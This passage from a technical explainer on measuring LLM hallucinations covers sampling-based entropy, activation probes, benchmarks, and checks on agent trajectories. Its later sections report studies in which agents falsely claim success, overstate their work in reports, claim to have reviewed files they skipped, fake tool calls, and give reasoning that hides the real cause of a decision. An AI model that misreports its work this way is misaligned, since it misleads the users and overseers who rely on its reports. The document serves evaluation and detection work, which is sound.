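|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Model judges its own answer | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 86–96% | 75–86% |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow almost directly from its definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, and no correct answer can have a lower entropy, so the count-based version could reach at most 50%. It falls below that whenever the model words correct answers differently enough that they are put in separate groups, or gets the question right most of the time but not always.

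Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, sampling will miss a growing share of their errors. However, Tan and colleagues sampled with fairly little randomness, and more randomness would probably have reduced the agreement between samples.

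A second model can catch errors that the first makes consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Asking a model from another developer is therefore an easy extra check, although two models may well repeat the same misconception if it is common on the web. The check wouldn't help the refund assistant if both models were given the same handbook.

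### When different answers are all fine

Variety can be harmless too. If a model is asked ten times to name a new café and gives ten different names, the entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30, though none of the answers is false. The same happens with poems, gift ideas and questions with several right answers, such as "Name a river in France".

Even on factual questions, grouping answers too strictly can cause errors. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The entailment check put these in separate groups because the year alone doesn't entail the day, and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) averages the similarity of every pair of answers instead of grouping them. This reduces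 the effect of such mistakes, but similarity scores again make it hard to separate "14 March" from "24 March".

Pesaranghader and Li warn that too much randomness in sampling inflates the entropy, while too little can hide real inconsistencies. Two entropy figures are comparable only if the evaluator used the same sampling settings, number of samples and grouping method for both.

### Signals from the model itself

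Besides sampling, a model's stated confidence, its word probabilities and its internal activity all carry some information about whether an answer is right, and they can be measured without a reference.

**Stated confidence** is the simplest measure. The evaluator asks the model how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats a low number as a warning. This takes one short extra reply, but models tend to overstate their confidence, as they did on SimpleQA.

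**Token probabilities** show how likely the model considered each word or word fragment as it wrote. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should strongly favour "footballer", but after "John Smith is a", many continuations are plausible. Perplexity summarises the probabilities $p_t$ of an answer's $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right).$$

A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a perplexity of 1.11. If one of them is an invented year with a probability of 0.1, the perplexity rises only to 1.24, because it is averaged with 19 ordinary tokens. Scoring the sentence by its least likely token avoids this averaging, but it may flag an unusual word that is accurate.

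A related method, self-evaluation, shows the model its own answer and measures the probability the model assigns to "false", so the score concerns the answer's content instead of its wording.

**Activations** are the numbers a model computes internally as it turns a prompt into an answer. A researcher can collect them for answers already labelled right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart.

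| Signal | Access to the model | Labelled answers for training? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | No |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | No |
| Semantic entropy, by counting | Text | No |
| Semantic entropy, weighted | Text and token probabilities | No |
| Perplexity and self-evaluation | Token probabilities | No |
| Activation classifier | Internal activations, so usually an open-weight model | Yes |

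An activation classifier needs no reference to score a new answer, but someone needed one to label its training examples. The other no-reference methods also need some human labels to set a sensible cutoff.

Trained classifiers can do very well, but results vary between studies. On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports an AUROC of 89% for a simple activation classifier, against 73% for perplexity and 68% for semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy did better, averaging 79.0% against 68.7% for their own simple classifier, which did even worse when trained on questions from a different dataset.

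### Sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets

These studies used different models, prompts and questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same responses to 17 datasets. Eight datasets cover question answering, two cover maths, two cover code, and there is one each for RAG, summaries, science, tool calls and multilingual reading. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated the responses, plus five extra samples per prompt for the methods that need them.

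These are the AUROCs, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B. SelfCheckGPT appears twice because Li and colleagues tested two versions.

| Detector | Evidence | Questions | RAG | Summaries | Maths | Science | Code | Tool calls | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 68.5 | 61.2 | 55.9 | 66.4 | 63.5 | 58.8 | 54.5 | 51.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | Samples | 72.9 | 70.0 | 61.5 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 67.4 | 78.8 | 73.8 |
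| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | Samples | 73.7 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 81.0 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Lexical similarity | Samples | 65.7 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 74.7 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 76.0 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 83.2 | 69.2 |
| Self-evaluation | Probabilities | 71.6 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 62.9 | 50.5 |
| LN-Entropy | Samples, probabilities | 66.1 | 68.5 | 54.6 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 67.4 | 70.4 |
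| SAR | Samples, probabilities | 65.7 | 67.3 | 53.1 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| Semantic entropy | Samples, probabilities | 62.5 | 51.3 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 61.3 | 66.6 | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| EigenScore | Samples, activations | 62.0 | 56.5 | 50.8 | 72.1 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| CCS | Activations | 55.5 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| HaloScope | Activations | 60.6 | 61.3 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 58.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
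| SAPLMA | Activations | 81.0 | 78.0 | 66.6 | 83.3 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 93.2 | 68.2 |
| MIND | Activations | 77.5 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 64.0 | 92.2 | 72.7 |
| SEP | Activations | 81.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 82.5 | 76.2 | 68.4 | 87.8 | 69.8 |
| ICR Probe | Activations | 60.7 | 57.3 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| PRISM | Activations | 82.0 | 80.2 | 67.7 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 67.8 | 87.5 | 61.4 |

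The trained classifier SAPLMA had the best result, 93.2% on tool calls, where the model has to pick a tool and fill in its inputs. Trained classifiers also led on questions, RAG, summaries, maths and science. But SelfCheckGPT did best on the multilingual test, and EigenScore, which measures how much activations vary between samples, did best on code.

The ranking of methods changed with the model. On summaries by the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT came first with 70.0%. On maths with Qwen3-14B, LN-Entropy, which averages the improbability of the samples, came first with 82.5%. Access to activations did not guarantee a good score either. On Llama-3.2-3B, MIND averaged 75.5% across all datasets, while CCS averaged 56.7%, below even stated confidence.

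Semantic entropy scored barely above chance on RAG, summaries and maths. This is probably partly because Li and colleagues grouped whole responses, and two long responses rarely entail each other in full, even when they reach the same conclusion. On maths, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored 81.0% using the same five samples, so the samples contained useful information that the grouping lost. Semantic entropy worked best on the kind of short factual question it was designed for, scoring between 70.9% and 79.1% on the four models on TriviaQA, a dataset that Farquhar and colleagues had also used.

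Sampling is also slow. For up to 100 prompts to Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy took 444 seconds, while perplexity took 4.5 seconds because it uses probabilities the model had already computed while generating its answer.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The four main models that Li and colleagues tested are small by current standards. They added Llama-3.3-70B on seven datasets, where semantic entropy scored between 56.7% and 72.7%, but tested no commercial model. They also used only five samples, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues.

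GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses by comparing them with reference answers. That is reasonably safe for trivia questions, but a faithful summary could get the wrong label if it reports different facts from the reference, which is presumably the dataset's own summary. Noisy labels would pull every detector's score towards 50%, which may be one reason why none exceeded 70% on summaries.

Some test sets are very small. One of the two code datasets has 33 test responses for Llama-3.2-3B, and perplexity's 52.6% there has a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 77%. Li and colleagues also reverse a detector's scores if it ranks answers backwards, so an AUROC of 45% becomes 55%. Semantic entropy's 51.3% on RAG may therefore have been 48.7% before reversal. A team without labels couldn't make this correction because it wouldn't know the ranking was backwards.

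The comparison between trained and untrained methods is uneven too. The trained classifiers learned from 60% of each dataset and were tested on questions from the same dataset. Seven of the eight activation detectors used the labels in some way, including CCS and HaloScope, which were designed to work without them. In the small runs that measured cost, with at most about 60 training examples per dataset, SAPLMA averaged 58.3% and perplexity 77.3%. Those test sets were very small, but SAPLMA's drop suggests that a classifier trained on a few dozen answers may perform poorly.

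### Studies that favour sampling

Other researchers have had more success with repeated answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that agreement between samples separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence or perplexity did, on every dataset and with both models it tested. But averaged over OpenHalDet's question-answering datasets, perplexity beat both versions of SelfCheckGPT on all four models, though by less than 0.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B, so which method works better depends on the setting.

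The most favourable recent evidence comes from Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*. They trained a simple classifier to combine several scores and tested it with two Gemini and two GPT models on nine datasets, using ten samples per prompt. The best combination beat the best individual score in 30 of 32 settings, even though they used the test data to pick the best individual score. Combinations that used only the text of the samples did nearly as well as those with token probabilities.

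For both Gemini models, the best combination reached an AUROC of 90% on a set of difficult maths problems and 85–89% on code. These figures are well above most of OpenHalDet's. The short-answer labels are probably better too, since two people who checked 400 of them agreed with the automatic grader 96% and 99% of the time.

But the combinations need labelled answers. The gains appeared with as few as 100, which is a modest amount of work for a shop or a hospital, though someone still has to find out whether each answer is true. A combination trained on one dataset usually kept its advantage on another from the same field, beating the best individual score in 23 of 28 such tests.

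Long answers remained difficult. Chauhan and colleagues scored individual claims in texts about rivers and mushrooms, about 32 per response. On the river texts, the best combination reached only 71% for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4o-mini. Together with OpenHalDet, this suggests that sampling is most useful for short answers and maths, and much weaker for long prose, which is what most people mean by free-form text.

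### From a ranking to an error rate

A scorer with an AUROC of 75% ranks answers well enough to decide which ones a person should read first, but it doesn't show how many are wrong.

Disagreement does set a minimum number of wrong answers when a question has only one right answer, because at most one group of samples can be correct. In the three examples above, at least 1 of the 10 answers about Curie and 6 of the 10 about the library must be wrong, but none of the 10 about refunds has to be. The minimum is therefore 7 of 30 (23%). In fact, all ten refund answers are wrong, so the true figure is at least 17 of 30 (57%). If the library opened in 1950, it is 21 of 30 (70%), though the entropies are unchanged.

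A team can also lower the average entropy without correcting any errors. Turning off the randomness makes the ten library answers nearly identical, so the score falls from 1.28 to about 0, but the model's output still contains an invented date. A falling entropy score is therefore no evidence that a model has become more truthful.

Braintrust's recipe for free-form text, repeated sampling with no reference, works better for choosing which claims to look up. Ten different dates for the library are a good reason to search for the real one. The ten identical refund answers would go to the bottom of the reviewer's list, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of low-scoring answers.

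## What should be scored when an agent works in many steps?

An agent that handles refunds leaves far more evidence than a chatbot that writes a biography. Its trajectory contains the customer's request, every tool call and everything the tools returned, so a scorer rarely has to rely on comparing repeated answers. But a trajectory also contains several kinds of statement, which need to be checked against different references.

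### Five things to check

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's trajectory into steps, each made up of a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is the model's reasoning, the action is usually a tool call, and the observation is what the tool returns. At the end, the agent gives an answer or changes something in the world, and it often reports what it did.

| What to check | Example of an error | Reference |
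|---|---|---|
| The plan's premises | The agent assumes the customer is a trade buyer, though nobody said so | Task instructions and earlier tool outputs |
| The tool call | It looks up order 4471 instead of 4417, or fills in a field the tool doesn't have | The user's request and the tool definitions |
| The reading of the output | The tool returns "2 June" and the agent writes "12 June" | The tool output |
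| The result | It refunds an order that is too old | A gold answer, or the correct end state of the database |
| The report | It says it emailed a receipt but never did | The action log |

The shop's rules are another reference for checking both the agent's actions and its statements. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) scores the two separately. An agent can follow the policy by refusing a late refund but misreport it by telling the customer that the limit is 7 days.

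A tool call needs two references because it can be valid and still be wrong. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight from London to Paris. The agent enters Berlin as the destination, the tool returns a flight number and a price, and the agent presents the flight to the user as one to Paris. Berlin is a valid destination, and the flight number and price match the tool's output, so only a comparison with the user's request reveals the mistake. Braintrust's recipe for agents, which checks tool outputs and the final answer, has no separate check for this.

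Scoring only what the user reads would also miss many errors. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human annotators marked where hallucinations occurred in agents' runs on industrial tasks. They found 70 in actions, 58 in responses, 40 in thoughts and 11 in observations, so about two-thirds were outside the responses.

### One misread date

Suppose a customer writes to the shop on 20 June to ask for a refund on a £40 pair of shoes. The parcel arrived on 2 June and the refund period is 14 days, so the agent should refuse.

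| Step | What the agent does | Faithful to what it had? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the customer's account | Yes |
| 2 | Finds the order | Yes |
| 3 | Looks up the delivery, gets "2 June" and writes "12 June" | **No** |
| 4 | Looks up the refund period: 14 days | Yes |
| 5 | Works out the deadline: 26 June | Yes |
| 6 | Checks today's date: 20 June | Yes |
| 7 | Concludes that the request is in time | Yes |
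| 8 | Looks up the price: £40 | Yes |
| 9 | Refunds £40 | Yes |
| 10 | Tells the customer that it has refunded £40 | Yes |

Nine of the ten steps are faithful to the information the agent had at the time, so the agent scores 90%, but the shop has paid a refund it didn't owe. The score also depends on how the scorer treats errors carried over from earlier steps. Steps 5 and 7 follow from "12 June" but contradict the delivery record, so a scorer that compares every step with the original tool outputs would fail them too and report 70%.

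Harmless extra steps would also dilute this score, just as padding dilutes the claim rate for long answers. Reporting the result and the first bad step avoids this problem.

### An invented step and a correct refund

Now suppose the parcel arrived on 9 June, and the delivery tool returns an error at step 3. The agent writes "12 June" anyway. The customer is entitled to a refund until 23 June, so paying the £40 is correct. The step score is again 90%, but checking the result reveals no error.

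The shop still has a problem, because an agent that invents a date when the tool fails may do it again for a parcel that arrived months ago. Checking step 3 against the tool's output would catch the invented date the first time.

Cao and colleagues looked for hidden faults of this sort in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Of the runs scored as successes on the benchmark, 27–78% failed at least one of six further checks, depending on the model and the domain. Four of the checks compare the agent's statements and actions with the policy, the tool data and the log, but the other two cover whether the agent respected the user's preferences and answered every question, so these figures aren't hallucination rates. Another reason for caution is that GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested.

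In a similar check, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that 48 (83%) broke a required procedure. Some of these faults, such as skipping a mandatory tool, involve no false statement. A shop may care about them just as much as invented dates, but it should count them separately.

### Which step was responsible?

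A developer who wants to fix an agent needs to know where a run first went wrong. AgentHallu is a benchmark for this task, with 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks. They average 7.6 steps, and 443 of them end in a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would make the result right:

$$t^*=\min\{\,t:\ y(\tau)\neq y^{\text{gt}}\ \text{and}\ y(\tau^{(t)})=y^{\text{gt}}\,\}.$$

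Here $y(\tau)$ is the answer from the original run, $y^{\text{gt}}$ is the gold answer, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps redone. In the first refund example, correcting step 3, 5, 7 or 9 would have stopped the payment. Step 3 is the earliest of these, so $t^*=3$.

This definition requires a wrong result, so the run with the invented delivery date counts as free of hallucination. It is also broad enough to include arithmetic mistakes and going along with incorrect information from a user, so the results are best read as a measure of general error detection.

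Language models suggested which step was responsible for any hallucination in each run. Human annotators then checked the suggestion and traced errors carried over from earlier steps back to their source. Before discussing their differences, the annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible.

The judges did much worse. These are the percentages of hallucinated runs for which each model named the right step:

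| Judge | All | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | Human interaction | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 25.4 | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 26.8 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 4.9 |
| Average of five proprietary models | 35.7 | 26.9 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 47.9 | 11.6 |
| Random guessing | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

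Liu and colleagues suggest that scores on tool use are low because judges struggle to keep track of the state of the environment. Missing calls may add to the difficulty, since they leave no false sentence to notice, and 32 of the 103 tool-use errors are calls the agent should have made but didn't. Vague labels probably don't explain the low scores, because the annotators agreed on the step more often for tool-use tasks (85.4%) than for any other kind.

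Liu and colleagues deliberately made the set hard by having four models label each candidate run and removing the runs on which all four agreed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the four, so both were then tested only on runs where the models had disagreed. They would probably do better on ordinary runs, and newer models may do better still.

Accuracy also depends on how the model reads the run. When GPT-5 received the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error, its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's result in the table, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens. With the whole run in one prompt, GPT-5 found the step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

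A judge can also score well on such a test without understanding the run. If most errors in a dataset happen at the first step, always answering "step 1" will often be right. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares a judge with three fixed rules, which always pick the first, middle or last step, and subtracts the best rule's accuracy from the judge's. A judge that finds 41% of the faulty steps when "always first" finds 35% has gained only six percentage points by reading the run. AgentHallu's main results include random guessing but none of these rules.

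### Agent runs against ordinary text

Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models on agent runs and factual text in the HaluCheck benchmark. They took real runs and had language models insert a single error in the plan, in a tool call or in the reading of a tool's output, then adjust the later turns to match. In one example, a tool returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8.

GPT-5.4 was the best model on English runs, where it was right 72.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best on Chinese runs, with 64.6%. Gemini was also best at detecting factual errors in text, at about 84% in both languages. Half of the test examples contained an error, so chance was 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% on the Chinese runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50%. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point.

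Agent runs were harder to check than text, which is surprising because the judge had the request, tool definitions and tool outputs in its prompt for the runs but had to check the text from memory. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the length of the runs and the dependence of each step on earlier ones. But the test design may explain part of the gap. A text could contain several altered names and numbers, and the judge needed to notice only one, whereas an agent run had one original error. Human checks of samples also found only 84% of the inserted errors in Chinese runs valid, compared with about 98% of those in text.

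Inserted errors may not resemble natural ones either, because across the 14 models, accuracy on the English runs correlated only weakly (0.17) with accuracy on AgentHallu.

HaluCheck's figures for locating errors are not directly comparable with AgentHallu's much lower ones, because HaluCheck counts only the hallucinated runs that the judge has flagged, while AgentHallu counts all hallucinated runs. In HaluCheck, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right turn in 76.2% of the flagged runs in English. If a judge flags 60 of 100 hallucinated runs and names the right step in 45 of them, it scores 75% by HaluCheck's method and 45% by AgentHallu's.

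### Letting a program check

For some parts of a trajectory, a program can do the checking and no judge is needed. Invented code is the simplest case. The HalluHard benchmark distinguishes three kinds of coding hallucination, and Fan and colleagues give examples of each:

| Code | What doesn't exist | A check |
|---|---|---|
| `pip install pandas-pro==9.4.1` | The package | Look it up in the package registry |
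| `from numpy import dataframe` | The item to import | Import it |
| `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | The function | Search the installed package for it |
| `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | The argument | Run the line |

The last example shows why running code can be better than looking things up. Python's `json.loads` accepts extra named arguments and passes them on to another function, so its definition doesn't rule out `ignore_comments`, and the error appears only when the line runs.

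Fan and colleagues used a web-searching judge instead of running the code. The judge read whole responses, because a search might not find a function that the response itself defines. It found hallucinations in 15.8% of GPT-5.2 thinking's coding responses when the model had web search on, and in 32.2% when it didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search, at 29.0% compared with 25.7% without.

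Running the whole response in an isolated environment would also handle functions that the response defines. But a crash doesn't always mean the agent hallucinated, because code can also fail for reasons such as a missing password or an older version of a package. Code that runs may still not do what the agent says it does, and only a test of its behaviour can show whether it does.

For agents that change records, a program can compare the database after the run with the state it should be in. τ²-bench does this for its customer-service tasks. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping, uses tests of what the agent changed. In the refund example, the program checks whether the payments table contains a £40 refund for that order. Someone has to decide the right outcome for each test task in advance, as with a gold dataset.

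Live traffic has no such decisions to compare with, but a program can still check whether the agent did what it says it did. If the agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund, the program can look for the refund in the database. This shows whether the agent's statement is true, but not whether the customer was entitled to the refund.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that the agent's last message claimed success in 36% of 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench. The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecoms tasks, where the simulated user could independently check the state of the system. Because most runs succeeded, these false claims made up about 6% of all 9,876 runs.

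LLM judges were poor at spotting them. Advani tried five models and several prompts, including one with the full task specification, and none exceeded an AUROC of 65%. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen in training, but it needed labelled runs and might fail if agents changed their phrasing. The judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old.

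### What agents say they did

People who delegate long tasks often read only the agent's report, so the report should have its own score. Scorers can check it against the action log without knowing whether the work was good, so an agent that fails and says so counts as reporting faithfully.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 such claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

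Agents had done real work behind many of these claims. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. A scorer that checked only whether tests had run and a push had succeeded would have passed this report. The scorer also needs to check whether the work went where the user asked.

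Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of the ways reports go wrong and had it check each claim against the log. They compared this detector with the same model asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims, balanced accuracy calculated from the published figures was 92% for the detector and 78% with the simple question. The detector caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 60% with the simple question. The researchers who wrote the list also labelled the claims, so another team might see a smaller gain.

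This detector did far better than Advani's judges, and the newer model is probably only part of the reason. Advani's judges had to decide whether the task had succeeded, while this detector only had to decide whether the log supported a statement.

Some of the detector's mistakes came from being too strict. In one case, an agent said that installing some packages had created a particular file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, so the annotators accepted the claim. The detector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards.

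The same figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. With nearly six claims per report, almost three in four reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim if errors were independent. Yang and colleagues found about half that share, so unfaithful claims cluster in the same reports, and a reader who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the report.

### Did it read the files?

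Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested one kind of statement more precisely. They asked agents to review sets of files and say how they had gone about it. All the files fitted within the models' limits. The scoring combined a program with a judge:

1. The program found the lines that appear in only one file.
2. It searched the tool outputs for those lines. One was enough for a file to count as touched, so an agent could get credit for a file it had barely opened.
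3. For incomplete reviews, an LLM judge read the agent's report alongside a list of the untouched files and decided whether the agent had disclosed the gap.

The judge therefore never had to work out what the agent had done. Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files and counted how many the agents failed to report. These are the results for 1,140 runs by twelve models:

| Outcome | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
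|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32% | 32% |
| Left files out and said so | 13% | 77% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Left files out but claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, which make up 80% of the incomplete reviews, misleading. Only reviews in the last group contain a false claim, so the hallucination rate is 36% of all runs, or 53% of incomplete ones. Failing to mention a gap is an omission, like the allergy missing from a patient's summary.

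These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that agents working on small repositories rarely took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most of the 14 set-ups never did so in 12 runs. A team that tests its agent only on short jobs could easily make the mistake of concluding that the agent's reports are reliable.

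The errors also tend to appear in reports that claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents that build or improve other agents, compared final reports with the record and found nine that the record contradicted, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. A reviewer with limited time should probably start with the reports that claim complete success.

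Scoring an agent's steps depends on a log that the agent can't edit. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their trajectories. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the log, and the scorer should read the log instead of the agent's transcript.

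### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Whether an agent's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is a separate question. Researchers often call this "faithfulness" too, although the term also describes whether a supplied text supports an answer. Smyth and colleagues distinguish unfaithful reasoning, which leaves out what drove an answer, from false reports of actions, which misdescribe what the agent did.

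Suppose the refund agent writes, "The parcel arrived on 9 June and the limit is 14 days, so I will approve the refund." The delivery record and the rules support both facts. But the agent might have approved the refund because the customer threatened to leave a bad review, regardless of the delivery date. Comparing the reasoning with the tool outputs wouldn't reveal this, and neither would checking the action log, since the agent did look up the date and pay the refund.

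The evaluator has to change the suspected cause and run the task again, in this case by sending the same late request with and without the threat. If the agent approves the refund only when the customer makes the threat, and its reasoning never mentions the threat, the reasoning has left out something that affected the decision. Each version needs several runs because an agent may answer the same request differently by chance.

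## How can an automatic score be checked and corrected?

Every scorer described so far makes mistakes, and its published error rates come from other people's data. A team can measure the errors on its own task by having people label a sample of outputs and comparing their labels with the scorer's. The team can also use those labels to correct the scorer's estimate of the hallucination rate.

### Labelling a sample

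The sample should be drawn at random from the outputs that the score is supposed to describe. If people label only the answers that the scorer flagged, they learn how many flags are right but nothing about the errors it missed. They should label the answers without seeing the scorer's verdicts, which could sway them.

Labellers need written rules for borderline cases. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* includes the rules for TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 labelled RAG answers. Labellers marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned, or supplementary (a remark that makes no relevant claim). They could look up a general term online, but not a fact about a particular person, event or date. In one example, an answer correctly identifies Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer, but the correct label is "not mentioned" because the article never gives his job.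 A sentence that repeats a plain error in the article is labelled "supported". These last two rules suit faithfulness, and a team measuring factuality would need to reverse them.

At least two people should label part of the sample independently. After two rounds of training, the 18 TRIVIA+ labellers were right about 77% of the time individually, but 89% of the time when two agreed. So for the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. Two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then dropped the least reliable labellers and used three people per answer for the rest of the data.

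Raw agreement looks too good when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two people label 100 answers and each marks 10 as hallucinated, but only 5 of those are the same answers. They still agree on 90 of the 100. If each had picked 10 answers at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.44.$$

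A version of kappa for three or more people gave 0.46 on TRIVIA+. When kappa is that low, it is worth discussing the disagreements and rewriting the labeling rules before attributing errors to the scorer.

### Correcting the rate

The correction uses the two shares that balanced accuracy averages: sensitivity, $s$ (hallucinated outputs caught), and specificity, $c$ (sound outputs passed). If the true hallucination rate is $r$, the scorer will flag

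$$o=sr+(1-c)(1-r)$$

of all outputs. The first term is the hallucinations it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $r$ gives the correction:

$$r=\frac{o+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

FaithJudge, which shows its judge marked examples, caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and passed 176 of 203 sound ones in the tests by Tamber and colleagues. Its sensitivity is therefore 81.3% and its specificity 86.7%, and the correction works out as follows:

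| Rate FaithJudge reports | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | −5% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 42% | 42% |
| 60% | 69% |

When hallucinations are rare, most flags are false alarms, so the reported rate is too high. When the true rate is above 42%, missed hallucinations outnumber false alarms, so the reported rate is too low.

The negative rate in the first row is impossible, but it shows that a reported 10% can't be distinguished from zero. FaithJudge flags 13% of sound summaries, so it would be expected to report 13% for a model that never hallucinated. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 10.2% on the FaithJudge leaderboard is also below 13%, but most of the leaderboard's tasks come from RAGTruth, where the false-alarm rate may be lower.

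### How precise is the corrected figure?

Rates estimated from human labels have sampling error too. As with the shop's 200 test questions, a 10% rate measured on 200 labels has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way (twice the standard error).

A corrected score is less precise, because it combines three uncertain numbers. Lee and colleagues' formula, rewritten for hallucination rates, gives its standard error as

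$$\frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{o(1-o)}{n}+\frac{r^2s(1-s)}{m_h}+\frac{(1-r)^2c(1-c)}{m_s}},$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs scored, and $m_h$ and $m_s$ are the numbers of hallucinated and sound outputs that people labelled to test the scorer. If FaithJudge flags 20% of 1,000 new summaries, the corrected 10% has a standard error of 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval, which includes a small-sample adjustment, runs from about 2% to 17%.

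Scoring a million summaries would only reduce the standard error to 3.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from measuring false alarms on just 203 sound summaries. When hallucinations are rare, most of the outputs a team labels should therefore be sound, as they would be in a random sample.

Testing FaithJudge took 599 human labels. If people had instead labelled a random sample of 599 of the new summaries, they could have estimated the 10% rate directly, without a judge, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.

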